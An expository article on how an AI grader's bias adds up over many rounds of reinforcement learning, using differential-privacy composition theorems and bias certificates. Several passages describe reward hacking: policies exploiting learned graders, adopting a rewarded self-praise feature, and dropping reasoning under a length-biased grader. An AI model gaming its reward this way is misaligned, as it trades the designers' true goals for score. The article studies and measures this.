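# Accounting for an AI grader's bias over many rounds of reinforcement learning

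## How a grader's errors enter training, and what could be added up

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its responses and adjusting it to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a first phase in which the model learns to predict text. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response's score is called its *reward*.

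A short program can check the response to a mathematics problem with a known answer. No such program can check an essay or a piece of medical advice, so developers use a second AI model, the *grader* (also called a "judge" or "verifier"), to score these responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how this kind of training has spread from mathematics and code into medicine, science and open-ended writing, where it relies on graders. Graders make mistakes, and because training uses only the score, a wrong score changes the model as strongly as a correct one would.

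### One round of training

A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. A round begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy generates a group of G responses, and the grader scores every one of them. The algorithm then turns each score into an *advantage*, a measure of how well the response did against the others in its group:

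Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the score of response i, m is the group's mean score and s is the group's standard deviation. In the last step, the update, the algorithm raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, by more when the advantage is further from zero. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set ratio in one update. A penalty grows with the policy's distance from the *reference policy*, which is normally the policy as it stood before training. This distance is measured by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the reference, averaged over the policy's own responses. The updated policy then generates the responses for the next round.

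A single grading error can change the advantage of every response in a group. Suppose a group holds one correct response and three wrong ones, and an accurate grader scores them 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader mistakenly accepts one of the wrong responses, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then pushes the model towards the wrongly accepted response instead of away from it. It also pushes less strongly towards the correct response and more strongly away from the two remaining wrong ones.

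The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt. A grader that adds 0.2 to every score therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by 0.2. Dividing by s, however, can magnify an error. If four equally good responses all deserve 0.5 and a grader gives the two longer ones 0.51, the mean is 0.505, s is 0.005, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1, −1. A bias of 0.01 then affects training as much as the difference between right and wrong. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi mention, omits the division, so the same bias would produce advantages of only ±0.005.

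Real runs repeat the round thousands of times. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in total. They scored these responses with fixed rules. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, they also used learned graders, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because they found that training longer on those graders' scores may lead the policy to exploit the graders.

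### True reward, bias and random error

The score on which training acts is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the score that the designers would want the response to get. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI grader's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. In a slightly more general form than theirs, which lets the bias depend on the prompt x as well as on the response y:

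score(x, y) = R(x, y) + b(x, y) + e

R is the true reward, b is the *systematic bias* and e is the *random error*. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two errors by whether they depend on the prompt and the response. Random error is independent of both, given the true reward, and is usually modeled as flipping the verdict with a fixed probability. Systematic error is a function of the prompt and the response, as when a grader accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain keyword.

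The distinction matters because training changes the responses. Random flips occur at the same rate whatever the policy writes, so the *false-positive rate*, the share of bad responses that the grader accepts, stays constant throughout training. The rate of a systematic error depends on the policy, which can learn to produce or avoid the keyword.

Earlier studies found that AI graders often have a systematic bias towards longer answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as the difference between a grader's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A grader with accuracies of 85% and 65%, respectively, would have a length bias of 20 percentage points.

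A grader can also be biased against long answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, graded solutions to mathematics problems with a network that estimates whether a solution is correct. Its scores fell as solutions grew longer, which was partly legitimate because long solutions were more often wrong. So they compared only responses to the same problem with the same outcome, and still found a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. Holding the true reward fixed in this way isolates b from R.

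A grader with random error might reverse one verdict in seven by pure chance. Real graders come close to this on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI graders compared the same pairs of responses repeatedly, and their verdicts flipped at an average rate of about 14%. But the rate varied with the prompt, which would not happen if the error were strictly random. One grader had a flip rate of 56% on a reasoning question, and each had rates above 20% on eight of the 29 questions.

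When scores are 0 or 1, strictly random grading errors shrink the average gap between good and bad responses. If the grader accepts a bad response with probability p and rejects a good one with probability q, whatever the response looks like, good responses average 1 − q and bad ones average p. The gap falls from 1 to 1 − p − q, which is 0.7 when p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the group mean removes the constant p, so the error only rescales the learning signal by that gap (the division by s adds a further factor). The signal keeps its direction as long as the gap is positive.

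Random error also averages out. For a one-in-seven flip, the standard deviation is 0.35 on a single grading and about 0.015 on the mean of 512 independent ones. A bias of 0.05 in favour of long answers stays at 0.05 however many gradings are averaged. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about using AI graders to compare systems, where a larger sample of tasks reduces the variance but not the systematic distortion. Accounting for a grader's errors therefore mainly means accounting for b.

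### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers have long studied how small harms add up. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who can see how many staff are receiving prenatal care. The count doesn't identify anyone by itself, but if it rises on the day a new employee starts, the two counts and the starting date together reveal that the new employee is receiving prenatal care.

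Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. The definition starts from *neighbouring datasets*, D and D′, which differ in one person's record. Let M be a randomised procedure, for instance a count with random noise on top. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

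Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from an allowance, δ, for rare failures. Steinke suggests setting δ to one in a million or less.

The *privacy loss* of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under D and under D′. For example, each person in a survey might answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. The privacy loss of a "yes" is therefore ln 3, about 1.1, and the survey is (1.1, 0)-differentially private. The KL divergence that measures a policy's distance from its reference is an average of the same kind of log-ratio.

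Log-ratios suit long computations because they turn products into sums. If the same person answers twice, with fresh randomness each time, two "yes" answers have a ratio of nine and a loss of 2.2. Differential privacy is also immune to *post-processing*, which means that anything someone computes from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that output. To see why, let g be any function of the output. Then g(M(D)) is in a set T exactly when M(D) is in the set of outputs that g maps into T, and the inequality above already holds for that set.

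This arithmetic has been applied to a training run of 100,000 steps, for VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in 2025. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), each step used about 518,000 sequences of text, and the software capped the influence of each sequence and added random noise. Each step still leaks a little information, but the proved total for the whole run is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any one sequence of 1,024 tokens (word pieces). By post-processing, the guarantee also covers the finished model and any text it generates. This protection greatly reduced the model's performance, to about that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

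Training against a grader is similar in outline. It takes thousands of steps, each of which may carry a small distortion, and the software computes the new policy from the scores. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) borrow from differential privacy to construct a *bias certificate*, a proved bound on how far a grader's scores move under a stated kind of irrelevant change, such as new formatting. They expect AI graders to supply the rewards for autonomous feedback loops. If certificates added up as privacy losses do, a developer could certify each batch of gradings and sum the bounds to get a limit for the trained model.

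### What "cumulative bias" can mean

A limit of that kind needs a quantity to be a limit on, and "cumulative bias" has at least three meanings.

*Score movement* is the sum, over all gradings so far, of |b(x, y)|, the size of the shift that bias causes in a score. It is the easiest of the three to bound. If bias shifts each score by at most 0.01, then 5.3 million gradings give a total of at most 53,000 points. This total is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure how the shifts affected the model.

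*Policy change* is the difference that the bias makes to the trained model. Imagine two training runs with the same starting policy, the same prompts and the same random numbers, one with the grader as it is and one with b removed. The policy change is the divergence between the two final policies. Like differential privacy, this definition compares what happened with a neighbouring case that did not happen.

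*Reward loss* is the difference in average true reward between those two final policies. Designers care about this quantity most, but it is the hardest for them to observe, because they used a grader only for lack of a cheap way to measure true reward.

One of these quantities can be large while another is zero. The grader that adds 0.2 to every score accumulates more than a million points of score movement over 5.3 million gradings, but the policy change and the reward loss are both zero. A slight preference for British spelling might in time put British spelling into every response, which is a large policy change but, for most tasks, no reward loss. A preference for short answers can be much worse. For example, the policy stopped reasoning when Li and colleagues trained it on their grader's raw score.

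Even score movement depends on the policy as well as the grader. Wang and colleagues built a training environment that adds a known bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary grader's score whenever a response shows a chosen feature, such as self-praise. At each step, they track the average bonus separately from the ordinary score, which stands in for true reward. The average bonus is half the share of responses that show the feature, so it can climb from near zero to 0.5 as the policy adopts the feature, even though the rule for awarding the bonus never changes. Measuring the bias once, on the untrained policy's responses, and multiplying by the number of gradings would therefore give the wrong total.

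Differential privacy avoids this difficulty because the log-ratio that describes a single step is also the quantity that the final guarantee limits. A bias certificate limits how far scores move, but the designers want to limit policy change or, better, reward loss. It is therefore an open question whether a bound on single gradings also bounds score movement, policy change or reward loss over a whole training run. The first step in answering it is to examine why privacy loss adds up at all.

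## How privacy loss is added up over thousands of steps

A *composition theorem* bounds the total privacy loss of many steps from the loss of each. Later theorems give much smaller bounds than earlier ones for the same steps. An example that shows the difference is a run of 10,000 steps, about as many as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where each step is differentially private with ε = 0.01.

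### Basic composition

The simplest theorem adds up the values of ε, so k steps with the same ε have a total ε of kε. Steinke's proof starts from the fact that, if the steps use independent randomness, the probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of the probabilities of the single outputs. Replacing the dataset D with its neighbour D′ multiplies each of these probabilities by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(kε). If each step also has an allowance δ for rare failures, the allowances add up to kδ.

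In the example, the total is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Since e^100 is about 10⁴³, the guarantee would allow one person's record to make an outcome up to 10⁴³ times as likely, which is practically no protection.

Steinke also shows that kε is the smallest possible bound if the guarantee must cover every possible output. Suppose a statistician publishes k counts, and one person's record raises each of them by 1. The statistician adds noise to each count from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric about zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Whenever the noise on a count is positive, the loss from that count is exactly ε, so the total reaches kε if all k noise values are positive. This happens with probability 2^(−k), or about one in 10³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000 counts. A theorem that excludes such rare events can give a far smaller total.

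### Why the total can grow as the square root of the number of steps

In the survey with 75% truthful answers, a truthful answer has a privacy loss of about 1.1. To reduce that to 0.01, people have to answer almost at random, truthfully 50.25% of the time and falsely 49.75% of the time. A truthful answer then has a loss of +0.01, and a false answer has a loss of −0.01 because it is evidence for the wrong conclusion. The mean loss is 0.01 × (0.5025 − 0.4975) = 0.00005, which is 1/200 the size of the loss from any one answer.

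Over 10,000 such answers, the mean losses add up to 0.5. Positive and negative losses largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of answers, reaching 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The total is therefore approximately normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and exceeds 5.25 with a probability of about one in a million. It would reach 100 only if all 10,000 answers were truthful.

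The same holds for any step that is differentially private with a small ε. Write P(y) for the probability of output y under D, Q(y) for its probability under D′, and Z = ln(P(y)/Q(y)) for the privacy loss when y is drawn under D. Z always lies between −ε and ε, so its variance is at most ε². The bound on its mean comes from the fact that the probabilities under D′ must sum to 1:

E[e^(−Z)] = Σ P(y) · Q(y)/P(y) = Σ Q(y) = 1

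For small Z, e^(−Z) is approximately 1 − Z + Z²/2. Setting the average of this expression equal to 1 gives E[Z] ≈ E[Z²]/2, which is at most ε²/2. Steinke proves that E[Z] ≤ ε²/2 holds without the approximation.

The square root depends on each step's loss having a mean of order ε², even though the loss itself is of size ε. A person's record can make some outputs more likely only by making others less likely, so positive losses come with negative ones that nearly cancel them. If every step were instead certain to have a loss of +ε, the total over k steps would be kε.

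Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and differential privacy*, turned this into the advanced composition theorem. As Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it, k steps that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (ε_total, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, for any δ′ above zero, with

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

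The first term allows for fluctuation. It multiplies the standard deviation ε√k by √(2 ln(1/δ′)), the number of standard deviations needed to make the probability of a larger total at most δ′. For δ′ = 10⁻⁶, that number is 5.26. The second term is k times a bound on the per-step mean. For small ε, the bound is about ε², twice the sharper value of ε²/2.

For the example, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the total is 5.3 + 1.0 = 6.3, against 100 by basic composition. The two terms grow at different speeds:

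| Steps (ε = 0.01, δ′ = 10⁻⁶) | Basic total | Fluctuation term | Mean term | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 52.6 | 100.5 | 153.1 |

Running 100 times as many steps multiplies the fluctuation term by 10 and the mean term by 100. The mean term becomes the larger of the two at about 270,000 steps, and after that the total grows almost in proportion to k. The total therefore grows roughly as the square root of k only while ε is small and the run is not too long. At ε = 1 the theorem gives a worse bound than basic composition, because its mean term alone adds 1.72 per step, while basic composition adds 1.

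The tighter bound matters in practice because a smaller ε requires more noise. Suppose a developer wants a total ε of 1 over 10,000 steps. Basic composition allows an ε of only 0.0001 per step, while advanced composition allows about 0.0018, so the developer can add roughly one-eighteenth as much noise.

### The optimal theorem

The true total may be smaller than the upper bound given by the 2010 formula. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the smallest total that is valid for every sequence of k steps with the same ε and δ.

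The proof relies on the randomised survey answer being the worst possible step. Suppose an ε-private procedure runs on one of two neighbouring datasets, D or D′. Someone who receives only a randomised answer to "is it D or D′?", truthful with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), can generate outputs with the same probabilities as the procedure's. The procedure's output is therefore equivalent to a post-processed version of that answer, and post-processing cannot increase privacy loss. So no sequence of k such procedures can cause more privacy loss than k randomised answers.

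The loss from k answers is easy to calculate. If ℓ of them are false, the total is (k − 2ℓ)ε. For a total of (k − 2i)ε, and steps without a δ of their own, the exact failure allowance is

δᵢ = Σ C(k, ℓ) · (e^((k−ℓ)ε) − e^((k−2i+ℓ)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k, summed over ℓ from 0 to i − 1

C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose which ℓ answers are false. The sum covers the cases where the loss exceeds the stated total. The first part of the sum is the probability of those cases under D, and the second part is their probability under D′ multiplied by e raised to the stated total. The first part minus the second is exactly the δ in the definition of differential privacy.

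In the example, this gives a total of about 4.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶, 22% below the advanced theorem's 6.3. Murtagh and Vadhan report savings of 30–40% in the cases they computed. Kairouz and colleagues also give a simpler formula that keeps the 2010 fluctuation term but replaces the mean term with kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This halves the mean term for small ε and brings the example's total to 5.8.

When the steps have different values of ε, the exact total is very hard to compute. The direct method sums over every subset of the steps, and 10,000 steps have 2^10,000 subsets. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They also give an efficient algorithm that approximates the total as closely as desired.

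"Optimal" here means the best possible when only ε and δ are known for each step. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) derives the exact total when every step satisfies two such pairs. In its example, earlier bounds are close to the exact result after 3 steps but much too high after 20. Noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the usual choice in machine learning, satisfies a curve of pairs, one for each δ. A developer who keeps just one point of the curve discards most of the information about the noise, and the resulting error grows with the number of steps.

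### The moments accountant

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) avoided this loss of information by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss itself. They were training neural networks on private data. At each step, for every example in a batch, their software computes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change based on that example. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, adds the gradients together, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and updates the model.

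The shortening, or clipping, limits the sum's *sensitivity*, which is the most an output can change between neighbouring inputs. Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Privacy loss under Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so such a step isn't ε-private for any ε without a δ, but large losses are extremely rare.

For a step with privacy loss Z, their *moments accountant* computes

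α(λ) = ln E[e^(λZ)]

for a range of positive numbers λ. If two steps have independent losses, the average of e^(λ(Z₁+Z₂)) is the product of the two separate averages, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The accountant can therefore add up α(λ) over all the steps, separately for each λ. At the end it converts the sum into an (ε, δ) guarantee with Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. Applied to e^(λZ), where Z is now the loss of the whole run, this gives

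δ ≤ e^(α(λ) − λε)

Every λ gives a valid bound, and the accountant uses the tightest one. For the cases Abadi and colleagues considered, checking λ up to 32 was enough.

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" compares the advanced composition theorem with the moments accountant on training where each step used a random 1% of the data and noise with a standard deviation of four times the clipping bound C. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the total ε after 10,000 steps was 9.34 under the advanced theorem and 1.26 under the moments accountant. After 40,000 steps, the totals were 24.22 and 2.55. The accountant's total roughly doubled when the number of steps quadrupled, as expected if it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

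The noise still reduced accuracy. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the network was right 98.3% of the time without privacy, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5.

### Rényi accounting

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, built a definition of privacy on the same quantity. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q:

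D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P(y)/Q(y))^α]

E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence, which is the mean privacy loss. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the largest possible privacy loss, which is the ε of the original definition. Between these limits, higher orders give more weight to rare, large losses. The moments accountant's α(λ) is λ times the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1.

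Divergences of the same order add up. Suppose the first step has a divergence of at most ε₁ and the second has a divergence of at most ε₂, whatever the first step outputs. The ratio for both outputs together, raised to the power α, is a factor for the first output times a factor for the second. Averaging over the second output gives a factor of at most e^((α−1)ε₂) for each possible first output, and averaging over the first then gives another of at most e^((α−1)ε₁). Taking the logarithm of their product and dividing by α − 1 gives a total divergence of at most ε₁ + ε₂. To convert a total divergence ε of order α into an ordinary guarantee with failure allowance δ, the developer adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) to ε.

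Gaussian noise makes the sum very simple. If the output has sensitivity Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, each step costs

αΔ²/(2σ²)

With Δ/σ = 0.01, a step costs 0.00005α and 10,000 steps cost 0.5α. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the final guarantee is

ε_total = 0.5α + 13.8/(α − 1)

The developer can choose α. The total is lowest, about 5.8, at α ≈ 6.3. At α = 2 it is 14.8, mostly because of the conversion, and at α = 20 it is 10.7, mostly because of the steps.

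This is close to the result for the randomised answers because the privacy loss of one such Gaussian step has a mean of 0.00005 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as for one randomised answer with ε = 0.01. After 10,000 steps the total is again normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Steinke gives an exact formula for this Gaussian case, which yields 4.9, the same as the optimal theorem. Rényi accounting is slightly less precise, but its arithmetic works even when every step has a different amount of noise.

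### Random subsampling

A total of 5.8 is still weak protection, since it lets one record make an outcome about 320 times as likely. Developers can lower the total without adding noise if each step uses a small random batch of the data. Suppose that each record enters the batch with probability q. The output distribution with the record in the dataset is then a mixture. With probability 1 − q the record is left out and the distribution is the same as if the record did not exist. With probability q the record takes part and can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. The overall factor is therefore at most

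1 + q(e^ε − 1)

If q = 1%, subsampling reduces this factor from 2.72 to 1.017 for a step with ε = 1, so the privacy loss is 0.017 instead of 1. For ε up to 1, Abadi and colleagues estimate the privacy loss of a subsampled step as about qε, with a failure allowance of qδ.

The mean loss falls even faster because it depends on the square of the size of the loss. When subsampling makes the loss a hundred times smaller, the mean becomes about ten thousand times smaller. Consistent with this, Abadi and colleagues find that α(λ) shrinks in proportion to q². This effect is largely why the total in their run of 10,000 steps is only 1.26. With the same noise but all the data at every step, Rényi accounting would give about 430.

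This reduction in privacy loss requires that batches are chosen at random and that an observer doesn't know which records were in them. Abadi and colleagues calculated their totals as if each example had been picked independently, but software usually shuffles the data and cuts it into batches because that is more efficient. Even in private training, the accounting can therefore describe a slightly different procedure from the one that ran.

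### What the theorems require

All these results rest on three premises, which a similar rule for a grader's bias would have to satisfy or replace.

The distributions under neighbouring inputs must overlap, so that any output possible with D is also possible with D′. An exact count violates this. If the count is 41 with D and 40 with D′, which lacks one person, then an output of 41 is impossible with D′, and the ratio of probabilities and the privacy loss are both infinite. One such step makes the total infinite, however private the other 9,999 steps are. Mironov points out that a finite Rényi divergence implies overlap, apart from outputs of probability zero. A guarantee with a δ allows outputs that are impossible under D′, but only up to a total probability of δ. In practice, Gaussian noise provides the overlap because it can turn either count into any number.

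Each step must also draw new noise. In the prenatal-care example, suppose the true counts before and after the new employee starts are 12 and 13. If the software adds the same noise of −3 both times, it publishes 9 and 10. Anyone can subtract these and learn that the count rose by exactly 1, even though each number was well protected on its own. If the software instead draws separate noise values, such as −3 and +2, it publishes 9 and 15, and the difference is noisy too.

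The privacy bound on each step must hold whatever happened in earlier steps, because step 500 starts from the model that the first 499 steps produced. Kairouz and colleagues model this as a game against an adversary who sees every output so far, then chooses the next procedure and the next pair of neighbouring datasets, within the agreed ε and δ. If ε itself may depend on earlier outputs, developers need the rules that Rogers, Roth and colleagues introduced in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. The game is a pessimistic model of training, since for some problems the privacy loss stops growing if the developer publishes only the final model.

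The losses in this game are no longer independent, because each step depends on the ones before. But after any history, the next loss of an ε-private step still lies between −ε and ε and has a mean of at most ε²/2, so positive and negative losses still cancel and the square-root bound on the total still holds. A per-step bound that held only on average over histories, or only for the models that developers tested, would not be enough, because an early output could lead to a state in which later steps lose much more privacy. Private training prevents this by clipping every gradient to a length of at most C, whatever model the earlier steps have produced.

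## What a bias certificate for one batch of gradings proves

A composition theorem can only add up bounds that already exist for single steps. For AI graders, the closest thing to such a bound is *average bias-boundedness*, a bias certificate that Feuer and colleagues proposed in March 2026. It covers an irrelevant change to one response in a batch.

### Neighbouring batches and sensitivity

A batch D consists of prompts and responses, along with circumstances that might affect the grading, such as formatting and order of presentation. The grader f maps D to a vector f(D) of d scores, one for each item. A neighbouring batch D′ differs from D in exactly one prompt-response pair, and the difference shouldn't matter under the grading criteria. Typical changes are new formatting and light paraphrasing.

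Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbours. Feuer and colleagues consider this too strict for graders, because the worst possible alteration might move a score across the whole scale. They fix one batch D and a *neighbour generator* T, which is a random procedure for producing altered batches. For example, T might pick one of 500 responses at random and have a language model change its layout. The grader's sensitivity is the root-mean-square distance between the original scores and the scores after an alteration:

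Δ* = √( E‖f(D) − f(D′)‖² )

E is the average over the alterations that T produces, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the grader scores each item separately, altering one item changes only one entry, so the length is the size of the change in that item's score.

Squaring removes the direction of the change, so a grader that is erratic about formatting but has no overall preference can have a high Δ*. For example, if bullet points raise half of the scores by 0.2 and lower the other half by 0.2, Δ* is 0.2 but the average shift is zero. That would not count as bias under the more common definition in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which requires a content-preserving change to shift the grader's average score.

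Feuer and colleagues include one kind of alteration in their definition that fits it badly. This alteration inserts a subtle error into a response to test whether the grader detects it. A good grader should lower its score because of the error, so low sensitivity to this alteration would be a fault.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let M(D) be the scores f(D) with separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each entry. M is (τ, δ)-average bias-bounded if

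Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ

The tolerance τ is a distance in score points, and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. This probability is taken over both T's random choice of an alteration and the noise.

The difference M(D) − M(D′) is the sum of the change in the grader's scores, Δ = f(D) − f(D′), and the difference between the two sets of noise, B. By the triangle inequality, its length ‖Δ + B‖ is at most ‖Δ‖ + ‖B‖. For any threshold a between 0 and τ, ‖Δ + B‖ can therefore exceed τ only if ‖Δ‖ exceeds a or ‖B‖ exceeds τ − a. The proof bounds the probability of each event and adds the two bounds.

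For the grader's part, Markov's inequality applies to the squared length, whose average is Δ*² by definition:

Pr[‖Δ‖ > a] ≤ Δ*²/a²

For the noise, every entry of B is Gaussian with variance 2σ². The quantity ‖B‖²/(2σ²) is then a sum of d squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution. A standard bound on the tail of this distribution shows that ‖B‖ exceeds τ − a with probability at most δ_B, provided that

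σ · √(2(d + 2√(d ln(1/δ_B)) + 2 ln(1/δ_B))) ≤ τ − a

The total failure probability is δ = δ_B + Δ*²/a². Feuer and colleagues give each part half of δ, which sets a to Δ*√(2/δ). Since a has to be smaller than τ, the certificate requires

Δ*√(2/δ) < τ

The algorithm grades the batch, grades m altered versions of it to estimate Δ*, and checks this condition. It then computes the largest σ that the noise condition permits and by default adds noise of that size, although any smaller positive σ is also valid.

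Many graders are too sensitive to meet the condition. Shrinking the scores toward a central value μ before adding noise fixes this. Each score x becomes αx + (1 − α)μ, where α is between 0 and 1. This multiplies every distance between scores by α, so the sensitivity falls to αΔ*. The central value should be fixed in advance or come from other data, because if it is the batch's own mean, altering one item shifts μ and therefore all the other shrunken scores.

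Because α can be as small as necessary, any grader can get a certificate for any τ and δ. The certificate is informative only if we also know how much shrinkage it took.

### A batch of 500 items

For 500 items scored from 1 to 5, with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, √(2/δ) is about 14.1, so the grader's sensitivity must be below 0.5/14.1, or about 0.035 points.

A grader with Δ* = 0.2 fails by a wide margin, and α has to be just under 0.177 to bring its sensitivity below the limit. With a centre of 3, the original range of 1 to 5 shrinks to about 2.65 to 3.35.

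The shrinkage is this severe because Markov's inequality uses only the average of the squared changes. If every alteration moved a score by exactly 0.2, no change would exceed 0.5, even without shrinkage. But a Δ* of 0.2 is also consistent with a grader whose scores stay the same under 99.5% of alterations and move by 2.8 points under the other 0.5%, and the bound has to hold in both cases.

The certificate covers a change to a single item, but a systematic bias affects many items at once. Suppose a feature of all 500 responses shifts their scores by 0.2, some up and some down. The score vector then moves by 0.2 × √500, or about 4.5. Multiplying by the shrinkage factor of 0.177 reduces this to 0.79, which is still above the tolerance of 0.5, even though the certificate holds for every one-item change.

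The proof doesn't require that only one item changes, so a generator that alters all 500 responses could also produce a valid certificate. The sensitivity in this example would then be 4.5 instead of 0.2, and α would have to be below 0.008, which would shrink the five-point scale to a range of about 0.03 points.

Shrinkage also reduces the real differences between responses. Before shrinkage, a gap of 2 points between a good and a mediocre response is ten times the shift of 0.2. Afterwards, the gap is about 0.35, which is still ten times the shift of 0.035. GRPO would cancel the shrinkage because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which shrinks by the same factor. The advantages would be the same as without a certificate, except for the added noise.

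### What the noise does

The noise condition for average bias-boundedness sets a maximum on the noise, because noise moves M(D) and M(D′) further apart and so uses up part of the tolerance τ. Differential privacy instead sets a minimum, and more noise gives a stronger guarantee.

The bound also holds without noise, and Markov's inequality alone gives a failure probability of at most (αΔ*/τ)² in that case. The table shows the example's grader, with Δ* = 0.2, at several shrinkage factors. The last two columns are for the case without noise.

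| Shrinkage factor α | Typical shift of one altered item | Largest permitted σ | Failure bound | Distance if all 500 items shift by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.176 | 0.035 | 0.0001 | 0.50% | 0.79 |
| 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.36% | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.16% | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.04% | 0.22 |

Without noise, the failure bound in every row is at most half of the permitted 1%. A developer who adds no noise could stop shrinking at α = 0.25, where the bound is exactly 1%. So the shrinkage provides the guarantee, and the noise makes it harder to achieve.

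Feuer and colleagues add noise for a different reason: they want the published scores to show how uncertain the grading is, so that nobody reads more into a small difference than the grader can support. In their conclusion, they describe the aim as making any sufficiently large bias pattern "indistinguishable from noise". The formula for σ works against this aim. For a fixed α, a more sensitive grader may receive less noise, and at the limit of the condition it may receive none. At α = 0.10, a typical shift of 0.020 is more than three times the standard deviation of the largest permitted noise, so it would often remain visible.

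### Tests on a benchmark

Feuer and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an AI grader judges many models' answers to 500 difficult user queries. They used four graders from 2025 or earlier: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the certified scores kept a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings, and the correlation exceeded 80% for most combinations of grader and bias.

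The paper gives τ as 0.5 in the abstract and figure captions but as 0.05 in the list of hyperparameters. The difference is large, because at 0.05 a grader with Δ* = 0.2 would need an α below 0.018, which would compress a five-point scale to 0.07 points. The paper also reports the correlation for QwQ-32B's sensitivity to formatting as 81% in the text and 88% in a caption.

High correlation with the original ranking doesn't show that the method removed bias. Shrinking all scores towards one centre by the same factor leaves their order unchanged and their correlation with the originals at 100%. If a grader ranks long-winded models too high, a procedure that keeps 99% of the correlation keeps most of that error. Correlation can also miss biases in the original scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited AI graders of student essays and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 for all of them.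 The largest effect in the audit was a difference in severity, which correlation can't detect because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

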